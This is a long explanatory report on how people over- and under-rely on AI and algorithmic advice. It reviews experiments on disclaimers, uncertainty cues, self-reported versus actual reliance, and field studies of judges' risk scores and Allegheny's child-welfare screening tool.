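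One group saw plain advice. Another saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it because the model might not have all the details of their situation. For a third group, the researchers highlighted the words that the model had generated with the least confidence. The last group saw reasoning that supported an answer without stating it, and had to work out the answer themselves. The table gives the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from a participant's first answer.

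| Form of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and implied answers both made people follow wrong advice less often. They also seem to have made people follow right advice less often, though those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer clearly improved the balance between rejecting wrong advice and following right advice. Surprisingly, it was also the simplest change and gave no information about the particular answer.

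The result may not hold up. The researchers compared the three changes with plain advice in 36 ways across the two tasks, without adjusting for the number of comparisons. The disclaimer's improvement only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not reappear in the bean task. On that task, the implied answer had the largest effect, but it was not an improvement. The share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, while the share who moved towards harmful advice fell from 85% to 57%. People had to do a little arithmetic to learn what the model recommended, and many apparently didn't do it.

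Each participant saw only four pieces of advice, too few to become habituated to the disclaimer. The researchers warn that a fixed disclaimer may stop working as people get used to it, and suggest varying it or showing it only when errors are likely.

Bo, Kumar and colleagues, in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, had already tried a varying disclaimer in a Canadian university course on databases. Students could use a chatbot tutor for an assignment. For about half of them, the researchers instructed the chatbot to end every reply with a reminder of its limits and a request to check its accuracy. The model wrote the reminder afresh each time, so the wording varied.

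The 199 students answered the first question alone, then revised their answers with the tutor's help. The question was hard and the tutor often misled them, so on average they lost marks by consulting it. Students who saw the reminders lost 0.05 out of a possible 1.0, and the others lost 0.14. Bo and colleagues write that the reminders improved performance, but a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

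Even if the effect is real, it may come from general suspicion, which helped here only because the tutor was mostly unhelpful. Students who saw the reminders did write longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22, which could mean they thought harder about what to ask. None of them mentioned the reminders in their comments afterwards. The experiment covered a single assignment, so it can't show whether varied wording keeps people careful for longer than fixed wording.

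### The source of a news story about warning labels

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 earlier studies in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, which appeared in June 2026. ("Hallucinations" are plausible but false statements by an AI system.) They conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In July, TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) relied on this review, not a new experiment, when it told companies that warning labels may be a weak safeguard.

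That conclusion depends on only a few of the 18 studies. The most direct is a randomised trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. Medical students made diagnoses with advice from ChatGPT, and some saw its standard warning. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the warning did not change how readily the students took the advice. In another study they cite, people read material meant to make them wary of AI as a source. They became more sceptical of AI in general, but specific false statements from an AI system influenced them as much as before.

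Blanchard and colleagues also count *To rely or not to rely?* as direct evidence that warnings change awareness more than behaviour. That reading is odd because the disclaimer was the only measure in that experiment that improved people's decisions about when to follow the advice. They do not discuss the Deusto experiments, which also found some benefit. The evidence, including those experiments, can fairly be called "weak and mixed", but "warnings fail" is too strong.

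Most studies record only whether people followed the advice, which doesn't show why a warning failed. People may not have doubted the answer, may have doubted it but not checked, or may have checked and missed the mistake. Each failure needs a different remedy. A rotating reminder might help someone who has stopped noticing the old one, but it won't help someone who checks and misses the mistake.

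### Cues that point to doubtful cases

Suppose a tool is wrong on ten cases in 100, and a radiologist has time to re-examine 20 of them. A general reminder gives her no reason to choose one case over another, so on average she will re-examine two of the ten mistakes. If a case-specific cue marks 20 cases as doubtful and seven of the mistakes are among them, she can re-examine those seven in the same time.

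Blanchard and colleagues regard targeted information as more promising than general warnings, but stress that few studies have tested it. In one experiment they cite, describing where an AI system tends to fail helped people find its errors on three different tasks. They also report that people accept fewer wrong answers when a chatbot cites its sources, which make checking easier. Explanations alone can lead people to accept more wrong answers, because they make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

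The highlighted words in *To rely or not to rely?* were also a case-specific cue, and they didn't clearly help. The researchers highlighted a word in pale pink if the model had given it a probability below about 61%, and in stronger red below about 37%. One likely reason the highlights didn't clearly help is that these probabilities reflect how sure the model is of its wording, not whether the claim is true. A model may be unsure which of two synonyms to write when the claim is correct, or state a falsehood in predictable words.

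A cue could instead come from other AI models. For example, three models could check the advice a chatbot gives physicians on each case, and a traffic light beside the advice could turn green if they agree with it and red if they don't.

Suppose the screen also shows the chatbot's accuracy on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. If physicians who saw both additions made better decisions than physicians who saw neither, we could not tell which addition was responsible.

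The accuracy figure is a kind of general reminder, since it is the same for every case, while the traffic light is a case-specific cue. The light might have produced the whole effect, or the figure might have contributed by making physicians more careful throughout. The figure might instead have made them more trusting, in which case the light alone would have worked better than both together. To find out, researchers would need two more groups, one shown only the figure and one shown only the light.

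Any organisation can add an accuracy figure to the screen in an afternoon, but to produce a traffic light it has to run three more models on every case and keep checking that their ratings are reliable.

### When the cue is wrong

A traffic light is also the output of AI systems, and reviewers can rely on it too much or too little. If it shows green beside a wrong diagnosis, the physician sees what looks like a second opinion supporting that diagnosis. The dermatologists in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues mostly gave up their own correct answers when they thought a source supported the model's wrong one, and a false green light could have the same effect. Three models trained on similar text may also make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experts.

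If the light shows red beside a correct diagnosis, the physician may reject it. These false alarms can outnumber the true ones even when the light is fairly accurate. Suppose again that ten of 100 outputs are wrong, and that the light turns red for eight of those ten and for nine of the 90 correct ones. Nine of the 17 red lights are then false alarms.

Suppose that without the light a reviewer rejects four of the ten wrong outputs and accepts all the right ones, making six errors. With the light, she rejects six of the eight wrong outputs marked red and accepts the two wrong ones marked green. She also rejects three of the nine right outputs marked red. She now catches six of the tool's mistakes instead of four, but makes seven errors overall because she accepts four wrong outputs and rejects three right ones.

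Experiments can contain far more errors than real work does. In *To rely or not to rely?*, half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong. If a warning light turned red for 40 of 50 wrong outputs and five of 50 right ones, 89% of its red lights would be correct. A warning can therefore seem much more reliable in such a trial than it would be at work with a tool that is usually right. Errors that researchers plant may also be easier for other models to detect than mistakes a model makes on its own.

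Frequent false alarms would bring back habituation. A radiologist who finds nothing wrong after most red lights will learn to dismiss them, as some of the phone users may have learned to dismiss warnings that never led to harm. Before showing reviewers a cue, an organisation should test it on old cases with known answers, at the tool's real error rate, and count the false reds and false greens. It should then tell reviewers both numbers so that they don't assume green means safe.

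### Rotating reminders for experts

No published study appears to have tested rotating reminders of an AI tool's limits on experts over weeks or months. The evidence for rotating reminders comes from students who installed phone apps, and the evidence on warnings about AI comes almost entirely from single sessions, mostly with non-experts. Blanchard and colleagues list support over repeated use as a question for future research.

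A trial could use the same design as the phone experiment. For several months, radiologists would see no reminder, a fixed one or a rotating one, with hidden test cases mixed into their normal work. Comparing the groups that saw reminders with the group that saw none would show whether either kind helped. The trial should also record reading times and missed cancers, because an animated message that keeps drawing the radiologist's attention takes some of it away from the mammogram.

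Until someone runs such a trial, a hospital that already displays a fixed reminder loses little by varying it. But it has no good reason to count the reminder as a safeguard, and it may gain more from identifying and marking the tool's doubtful outputs.

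## Why does what reviewers say about their reliance differ from what they do?

Stated reliance is what reviewers report about their trust in a tool or its influence on them. A hospital measures it when it asks radiologists who have taken a course whether they now trust the tool less and check its suggestions more. Asking is an easy way to find out whether the course worked, but stated reliance can be far from actual reliance, as an early experiment by Skitka's team shows.

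### Doubting the aid and following it anyway

Skitka describes this experiment and the later one on warnings in the same report. Forty students flew the simulated cockpit with the monitoring aid and another 40 flew without it. Like the later crews, those with the aid knew that it could fail but the gauges and map could not.

After eight flights, the students with the aid estimated, on average, that 82% of its directives had been correct and that it was 81% reliable at announcing events. The true figure for both was 94%. Yet they followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives (65%), and nine of the 39 students in the analysis followed all six. Thinking that nearly one directive in five was wrong gave them good reason to check the gauge, but they often didn't act on their doubts.

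The students' answers did give some information about how the students differed from one another. The table shows correlations, which range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation.

| What students reported after the flights | Correlation with events missed | Correlation with wrong directives followed |
|---|---|---|
| The aid missed a larger share of events | −0.32 | −0.28 |
| The aid gave a larger share of wrong directives | −0.35 | −0.44 |
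| The aid helped me respond more accurately | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| The aid let me off-load responsibility | 0.44 | 0.66 |

Students who estimated that the aid gave more wrong directives followed fewer of them. One sentence in Skitka's text says the opposite, that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. This is probably a slip, because it contradicts both the table and an earlier sentence.

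The students' carefulness may have caused their doubt about the aid, rather than the reverse. They estimated the number of its mistakes after the flights, and a student who kept looking at the gauges would have caught more mistakes and so given a higher estimate.

The closest relation was with students' reports of handing over responsibility. Perhaps people describe what they did with a tool more accurately than they judge its quality. But with only 39 students, the difference between 0.66 and 0.44 could easily be due to chance.

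Students gave their opinion of the aid. Reviewers can also predict how they will use a tool, or recall how much it influenced a past decision. Opinions, predictions and memories can each differ from behaviour, and the evidence on them comes from different kinds of study.

### Reported trust and behaviour

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) compared people's reported trust in an AI system with how often they agreed with it and switched to its answers. They concluded that trust and reliance are distinct and that researchers should measure them separately.

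Reviewers' stated trust in an AI can still be related to how often they follow it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, the correlation between the two was 0.43, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI's recommendations. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 32 of the 50 most trusting people in a group of 100 would also be among the 50 who followed the AI most. A hospital that used a trust survey to choose radiologists for extra training would do better than choosing at random, but it would still pick many of the wrong people.

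People who trusted the AI less used the underlying evidence more. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

Whether people follow a tool depends on how much they trust themselves as well as how much they trust the tool. That may be why students in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* rated a consistently wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, even though 61% had followed it on a final question they felt unsure about.

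Stated trust can also exceed actual reliance. Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, asked 360 people to classify 20 mushrooms as edible or poisonous. For each one, participants could decide themselves or hand the decision to an AI model without seeing its answer. By the end, most said they tended to trust the model, but they had handed over only 35% of the decisions. They were wrong on 45% of the mushrooms they classified themselves. If they had handed over every decision, they would have had four mistakes in 20 instead of about seven.

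This is a demanding test of trust, since some people may simply have wanted to make their own decisions. "A tendency to trust" also has no obvious equivalent as a percentage of decisions, so the experiment can't show exactly how far behaviour fell short of what people reported. But it does show that a survey could miss underreliance as well as overreliance.

### Doctors' opinions of AI

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to each choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for 16 patient cases. In some cases the doctors saw doses suggested by an AI system, with or without an explanation. In others they saw what their colleagues had prescribed, or no suggestion.

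The AI's suggestions shifted the doctors' fluid doses by about 90 millilitres an hour on average. The researchers had measured the doctors' attitude to AI beforehand with four questions, but it was almost unrelated to how close their doses were to the AI's. The correlations were about −0.08 for fluid and −0.07 for the other drug, and either could be due to chance.

Afterwards, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5. Doctors who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained suggestions more closely. Nagendran and colleagues therefore doubt that such ratings are a valid way to assess explanations.

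Two features of the experiment make the finding less striking. Closeness to the AI's dose, like an agreement rate, is an imperfect measure of influence. The explanations also had no more effect on average than suggestions without them, so there was little extra influence for the usefulness ratings to correlate with.

However, a review of many studies, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that clinicians' attitudes to AI, such as trust, consistently predicted whether they accepted its recommendations. The doctors in the intensive-care experiment may therefore be an exception.

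But the same review found that clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. If two radiologists both rely heavily on the tool, a hospital can't use a trust survey or an agreement rate to find out which one is missing the tool's mistakes.

### Forecasts and behaviour

At the end of a course, reviewers may have to say how they will use the tool. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give a reason to be careful with such answers in *The efficiency-gain illusion*. They asked one group of people whether they would prefer to do a series of small tasks alone or with an AI model. A second group did the tasks and could choose to use a chatbot.

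| Tasks | Share where people said they would use AI | Share where people used it |
|---|---|---|
| Easier, such as naming one Olympic medallist | 20% | 38% |
| Harder, such as naming five | 46% | 57% |
| All | 33% | 47% |

On five of the tasks, one of which was adding 27 and 56, an average of about 2% of people said they would use AI, but between 21% and 54% used it.

One group made the predictions and another did the tasks, so the experiment shows a gap between the groups but can't show that any individual misjudged herself. The researchers separated the groups because someone who has just said she would work alone may feel bound to do so. They also asked about preferences, which are not quite forecasts. A person may prefer to do her own arithmetic and still know that she'll use a chatbot if it is in front of her.

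Convenience may explain part of the gap. In a second study, Yu and colleagues found that people expected AI to save them 56 seconds per task, but it saved about eight, and it slowed them down on the easier tasks. In a third study, people who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 45% of the next tasks, while people who had worked alone chose it for 28%. A reviewer's classroom forecast of their own reliance could therefore become less accurate once they are using the tool all day.

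Accepting a suggestion that is already on the screen takes even less effort than opening a chatbot. The radiologist might sincerely expect to rely on her tool only for difficult images, and then accept its suggestions on routine ones because they look fine and she has 30 more to read.

### What people remember about their decisions

Asking people to explain a decision they have already made avoids the problems of forecasting, but they may misremember their reasons. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation bias*, had professional pilots fly a simulated modern cockpit whose automation sometimes failed. When the pilots described how they had made their decisions, they tended to remember expected cues that had not been there.

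In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) describes pilots in this research who said they had shut down an engine because they recalled several indicators confirming that it was on fire. None of those indicators had been present. She calls this "phantom memory" and suggests that experience can make it worse, because experienced pilots have a clear idea of what they ought to see.

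Mosier doesn't report how many pilots had such memories, but the finding still matters for any organisation that asks reviewers to write down why they agreed with a tool. A radiologist who accepts a wrong category could honestly list features that would justify it, including one that isn't in the image. An auditor who read only her notes would think she had checked carefully.

The pilots' reports of how accountable they felt did match their behaviour. Those who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. But Mosier and colleagues report that trying to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable, even if feeling accountable isn't what makes them careful. That weakens the case for Dratsch's suggestion that hospitals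 could reduce automation bias by making sure radiologists feel accountable.

### Risk scores that changed how people weighed risk

A risk score is supposed to improve a judge's estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. The judge must still decide how much that risk matters compared with the defendant's liberty. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested whether seeing a score also changes how people weigh risk against liberty, an influence they might not notice at all.

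Their 2,140 participants were members of the public, not judges or officials. Some decided whether to detain defendants before trial, and others whether to reject applications for government home-improvement loans. About half saw a risk score for each person.

To separate the two effects, the researchers needed to know how risky each case seemed to the people deciding it. Asking them directly would have drawn their attention to risk, so the researchers asked other participants to estimate the risk, with or without the score, and used the average estimate for each case.

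For loans, the score made people more cautious at every level of risk. When people thought an applicant had a 30% risk of not repaying, they rejected the application about 9% of the time without a score and 19% with one. For defendants, the score made people more sensitive to differences in risk. They became about six percentage points less likely to detain someone with a perceived risk of 30%, and about nine points more likely to detain someone at 60%.

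Afterwards, people who had seen scores expressed slightly less support for basing decisions on risk than people who had not. Green and Chen infer that participants did not recognise how the scores had changed their decisions.

That inference is plausible but indirect. People can think that officials should give risk less weight while knowing that they gave it a lot of weight themselves. The measure of perceived risk is also indirect, because the people who estimated risk were not the ones who made decisions. If the estimators copied the score more closely than the decision-makers did, some of the apparent change in caution would come from the method. The researchers ruled out some other explanations, such as the score making people more confident in their estimates.

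A course on the tool's accuracy would not address this kind of influence. An official could know exactly how often the score is wrong and still start giving risk more weight because every file shows a number for it.

### Inferring the weights from decisions

Green and Chen's method measures influence on groups. To estimate influence on one person, researchers can use policy capturing. In this method, described in *Information acquisition and cognitive processes during strategic decision-making*, a person judges a series of made-up cases in which the available information varies. The researchers then use regression to find the equation that best reproduces the judgements, and work out from it how much each piece of information (or "cue") mattered.

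Suppose a caseworker rates four benefit claims from 0 to 100 by how urgently they need checking. For each claim, she sees a tool's risk score and whether any documents are missing.

| Claim | Tool's score | Documents | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | Complete | 20 |
| B | Low | Missing | 35 |
| C | High | Complete | 65 |
| D | High | Missing | 80 |

A high score raises her rating by 45 points whether or not documents are missing. Missing documents raise it by 15 points whatever the score. Her policy is therefore:

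rating = 20 + 45 (if the score is high) + 15 (if documents are missing)

The tool's share of the total weight is 45 ÷ (45 + 15), or 75%. If the caseworker says she gave the tool 40% and the documents 60%, she has understated the tool's influence by 35 percentage points.

Real judgements are less tidy, so the method needs many more cases, and the equation never fits perfectly. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, Irish family doctors judged patients with back pain. The equations accounted for 78% of the variation in their ratings of pain severity and 71% of the variation in their ratings of the risk of future disability.

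Researchers can also compare a person's weights with the weights that would best predict the true outcome. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* did this for nurses who assessed patients' risk. On paper cases, the nurses gave too much weight to heart rate and temperature and too little to breathing rate, blood pressure and level of consciousness. In a more realistic simulation, they weighted heart rate more appropriately. Reviewers may therefore weigh information differently at work than they do on paper cases.

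A real AI tool may raise its score because documents are missing. The two cues then rise and fall together, and regression can't easily separate them, so the researchers have to vary them independently, as in the table. The weights also depend on the range of cases. If the tool's scores ran only from 45 to 55, they would probably move the caseworker's ratings much less than scores from 10 to 90, and the tool would seem less important to her judgements. As *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use* points out, the equation can predict a doctor's judgements without describing what she was thinking.

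### Do people know their own weights?

In early policy-capturing studies, people typically said they weighed many cues, but a few cues accounted for most of their judgements. Researchers concluded that people had little insight into how they judged.

Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty questioned this conclusion in experiments published in 1989 and 1992. They showed people the regression weights inferred for several judges and asked them to pick out their own. Many could, even when the weights they had stated matched the inferred ones poorly. People apparently know more about their own judgement than they can express as percentages. Recognition is an easier test, though, since a person might identify her own policy just by remembering that she had ignored one cue.

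These experiments did not involve AI tools, whose influence may be harder to recognise. A caseworker who sees a high risk score may read the documents more suspiciously. She would sincerely say that she based her rating on the documents. A regression would show that the score affected her rating, because the same documents led to a lower rating when the score was low.

A course could use both methods by estimating each reviewer's weights from practice cases, then asking her to pick out her own profile from several, one of which gives the tool very little weight. If she picks that one but her decisions followed the tool closely, she learns that she relies on it more than she thought, which a lecture on automation bias could not have told her.

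### Three explanations

The simplest explanation for the difference is that people can't observe a tool's influence on them. Suppose that 30 of 100 radiologists choose a particular wrong category for a mammogram when they read it without a tool, and 65 of another 100 choose it when a tool suggests it. The tool changed the decisions of about 35 people in the second group. But none of the 65 can tell whether she would have made the same mistake without the suggestion, because she never read the image without it.

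This explanation also predicts that people should judge their reliance more accurately when they can compare their answers from before and after using the tool. The medical students in the pilot by Hayden and colleagues could compare their rankings in this way, and their ratings of the chatbot's influence did reflect whether their accuracy had changed.

Some reviewers may instead describe their intentions accurately but fail to carry them out. Many of Skitka's students would probably have said they meant to check the gauges, but they were also busy steering. Mosier describes a later study in which pilots diagnosed problems with or without time pressure. When instruments conflicted, pilots generally took longer and checked more, but under time pressure they searched less thoroughly and missed relevant information. Similarly, a radiologist who fills in a survey in a quiet office may report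 what she does when she has time.

Reviewers may also give the answer they think their employer wants. After an hour of training on how overreliance harms patients, a reviewer is unlikely to write that she plans to accept whatever the tool suggests. None of the experiments above tested this directly, and most of their participants had little to lose by being honest. This pressure may be stronger at work, where an answer could affect someone's reputation. It could also have influenced the pilots' memories, since evidence of a fire would help justify shutting down a healthy engine. An organisation could test this explanation by randomly choosing some reviewers to answer anonymously and comparing their answers with those of the others.

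All three explanations are probably right for some people in some situations. The explanation that people don't notice the influence has the best support, because it fits the intensive-care doctors and the people who saw risk scores. Neither group had an obvious reason to lie, and neither had failed to follow a checking plan from the researchers.

Each explanation has a different remedy. Reviewers who can't observe the tool's influence on them need to see evidence of it, such as the answers they gave before seeing the tool's output. If reviewers mean to check but run out of time, a lighter workload may help more than further training. If they are telling their employer what it wants to hear, the organisation needs to change how it asks about reliance.

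### What surveys, logs and seeded cases can show

A survey after a course can't show that the course changed anyone's decisions. If the share of radiologists who say they "always check" the tool rises from 50% to 90%, they may be checking more, or they may have learned from the course that checking is the correct answer. More accurate self-assessment doesn't show that decisions changed either. After the logic tutorial by He and colleagues, some trainees estimated their own scores more accurately, but the tutorial had no clear effect on how people relied on the AI.

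Software logs are a better source because they record behaviour as it happens. They can show whether a caseworker opened the claimant's documents before she approved a recommendation, how long she spent on the claim and how often she overrode the tool. A log showing that she opened the documents for only 12 of her last 40 claims would disprove her statement that she always reads them.

A log can't show whether a reviewer read or understood what she opened. In the Berlin experiments, some students opened all the right displays and still followed a wrong diagnosis. Similarly, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that logs of chatbot conversations record what users say next but leave their beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved.

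Seeded cases, which are hidden test cases with known answers, partly fill this gap by showing directly how often reviewers accept right and wrong suggestions. If the organisation also shows the same cases to some reviewers without any suggestion, it can estimate how many errors the tool caused, as in the example of the 100 radiologists.

| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
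| Course survey | What reviewers understood, what they intend, and what they say gets in their way | Whether they check the tool or catch its mistakes |
| Software log | What they opened, how long they took, how often they overrode the tool | Whether they understood what they opened, or were right to override |
| Seeded cases | How often they accept wrong and right suggestions | Why they accepted them |

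The three sources are most useful together. Suppose radiologists accept six of ten wrong suggestions in seeded cases. If the log shows that they rarely opened the patient's earlier mammograms for comparison, the hospital should find out why, and the survey may be the quickest way to learn that the earlier images take a minute to load. If the log shows that they opened the earlier images nearly every time, faster loading won't help, and they may need more practice comparing them.

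To find out whether a course caused the difference, the hospital would still have to compare trained and untrained radiologists on the same seeded cases. It could easily also ask everyone beforehand how many of ten wrong suggestions they expect to catch. If the trained group expects to catch nine and the untrained group expects to catch seven, but both catch five, the course has raised the radiologists' confidence without making them better at catching the tool's mistakes.

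## What happens when trained officials use these tools at work?

American courts and child-welfare agencies have used risk scores for years. Many come from formulas simpler than the AI systems in hospitals, but officials who see the scores are in much the same position as the radiologist. Unlike most people in experiments, these officials have supervisors, caseloads and reputations to protect.

Records from these agencies can show whether decisions changed when they adopted a tool, but not what effect training had, because no agency seems to have trained some of its staff and not others for comparison.

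### Judges who overrule the tool

In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial. By default, defendants with low or moderate scores would be released without having to post money bail. Virginia had adopted a sentencing score in 2002 to select the lowest-risk quarter of nonviolent offenders for diversion, meaning probation, a community sanction or a shorter jail term instead of the usual sentence. Both states wanted to lock up fewer people, and both left the final decision to the judge. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) studied the effects in both states.

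| | Kentucky, before trial | Virginia, at sentencing |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before the reform | 63% of low- and moderate-risk defendants released | 34% of eligible offenders diverted |
| Rate after the reform | 67% | 33% |
| How often the median judge did what the tool recommended | 37% | About 40% |
| Range among judges | Almost never to over 70% | About 20% to almost 70% |

If Kentucky's judges had always followed the recommendations, the release rate would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by four, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform. (The release rates are higher than the median judge's 37% because they include defendants who paid bail.)

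Stevenson and Doleac don't report what training the judges received, so the figures can't show whether a course would have made a difference. They also don't prove the judges were wrong. Kentucky's default combined a prediction with a policy about how much risk is acceptable, and a judge could believe the prediction but disagree with the policy. Some Virginia judges may have had few local alternatives to jail.

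Still, some evidence suggests that judges also overruled the tool for bad reasons. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) cites research in which Kentucky judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

### Were the judges right to overrule it?

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this for bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The law there lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, which means failing to appear in court or committing a new crime before trial. The judges were therefore supposed to assess the same risk that the algorithm predicted.

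The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a lenient judge wouldn't look bad just for being lenient. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or get into trouble. If releasing the 70 with the lowest scores would have led to 12 such cases, her overrides made her decisions worse.

Nobody can observe how the defendants in jail would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. The researchers used differences between judges in release rates and defendants' misconduct rates to estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved.

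In one study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. These results depend on an estimate of something that can't be observed, but several estimation methods gave similar answers.

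The successful judges were no more experienced than the others, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less successful judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also overreacted to news, detaining more of their own low-risk defendants after police arrested another judge's defendant for a serious violent crime before trial.

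Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on the most relevant facts that the algorithm doesn't use, such as a defendant's finances when setting bail. They didn't test this, and the survey answers show only what good judges say they rely on, which may not be why they do well.

*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study, compared judges who often followed a tool's release recommendations with judges who rarely did. Of the judges, 15% followed the recommendations less than 40% of the time and 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges who often followed them released more than three times as many defendants as those who rarely did, but the share of defendants who reoffended was no different. Racial disparities in detention were smaller where judges followed the tool more. These results suggest that many rejected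 recommendations were sound, but because the judges chose how far to follow the tool, the comparison can't show for certain what would happen if a reluctant judge followed it more often.

Both studies therefore point to underreliance, which a course aimed only at overreliance could worsen. For every 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants, the median Kentucky judge follows the recommendation for 37 and overrules it for 63. A lecture on how algorithms fail is relevant to the 37 cases where she follows the tool, but it also gives her another reason to overrule it in the other 63. The same lecture would do less harm to a judge in the successful 10%, so a court would have to know which kind of judge it was training.

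*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) cites a national survey in which 79% of judges said their decisions always or often matched the tool's recommendations. The survey covered other courts and other kinds of recommendation, so it doesn't directly contradict the Kentucky figures, but the gap is wide enough that a court has good reason to check its own records as well as ask its judges.

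### A tool that judges did not look at

In Pennsylvania, a risk tool had even less influence, partly because many judges barely knew it existed. Since July 2020, the state's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument has estimated how likely offenders are to be convicted again. For those at low or high risk, it suggests that the judge get more information, usually a report on the person's background. The reports were meant to help judges find candidates for alternatives to prison.

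Pruss interviewed 15 judges, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall it affecting a decision to order a report.

The commission had promised six months of training and orientation from January 2020, but the pandemic derailed its information campaign. All but two of the judges had some misconception about the tool. Several asked Pruss to show them where its recommendation appeared on the sentencing form. One didn't believe that their county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. Another talked to Pruss while attending an online education session for judges, and would presumably have been counted as trained based on attendance.

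It is tempting to conclude that proper training would have solved the problem. But four of the judges were knowledgeable supporters of risk assessment, and only one of those four regularly consulted this tool. Pruss blames three features of the organisation, only one of which is about information:

- **Local practice.** Judges already had settled habits about when to order reports, and nobody she interviewed wanted to change them. In many counties the reports contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant.
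- **Changes to the tool.** Critics had argued for years that it would reinforce racial bias. In response, the commission removed the risk scores from view, so that judges saw only the words "Additional Information" or "NA".
- **Poor distribution of information.** Judges did not know what the tool did or where to find its output.

Ordering a report could also take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant might spend that time in jail. A judge who ignored the recommendation for that reason was not obviously relying on the tool too little. With better training, she would have known where to find the recommendation, but the report would not have been faster or more useful.

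Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to an interview, and those who did were probably more interested in the subject than most. But the commission's data support her conclusion, since judges ordered reports about as often after the tool was introduced as before.

### What Allegheny's call screeners learned about their tool

Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have given their tool more attention. When someone phones the county's hotline to report that a child may be in danger, a call screener gathers information and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has shown both of them a score from 1 to 20. The score estimates how likely the child is to be removed from home or reported again. A statistical model calculates it from government records on the family, including past contact with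 child welfare, the courts and public benefits programs.

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. The staff remembered some training from years before on how to run the tool and view the score, but few could recall anyone telling them which facts the model used or how much each one counted.

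The county had withheld this information on purpose because the tool's designers and administrators worried that staff who knew how the model worked might adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted. The county had published documents about the model online, but its own screeners didn't know what went into the score.

So the staff taught themselves. They bet on the score before running the tool and discussed surprising results with colleagues at nearby desks. Some ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how much that person's record affected the score. They often predicted scores correctly, but the tool still surprised and confused them. Guessing games also teach people to predict the score but not to judge whether it is right, because the screener sees the score at once and may never learn what happened to the child.

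Poor understanding of a score can also make people ignore it. In a simulated session described in *Sibyl* (2021), child-welfare screeners tended to disregard a model's prediction when it contradicted their intuition. Some said they didn't know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately. Training in how to interpret the score might have led them to rely on it more.

### Wrong scores in real cases

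A software fault in Allegheny created a rare test of whether staff catch a tool's mistakes at work. For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the model calculated some scores from incorrect data. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen.

Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong. This held even for the highest scores, where a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close a case without an investigation. People with little training in interpreting the scores therefore relied on the tool appropriately to some extent, in real cases and without knowing that anyone would check.

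The screeners may not have noticed that the scores were wrong. A screener who never looked at the score would show the same pattern, because her own judgement would agree with correct scores more often than with incorrect ones. But De-Arteaga and colleagues found that decisions changed markedly after the tool arrived, so screeners evidently gave it some weight. Most of the errors were small, so the fault is weaker evidence of how screeners would respond to a wildly wrong score.

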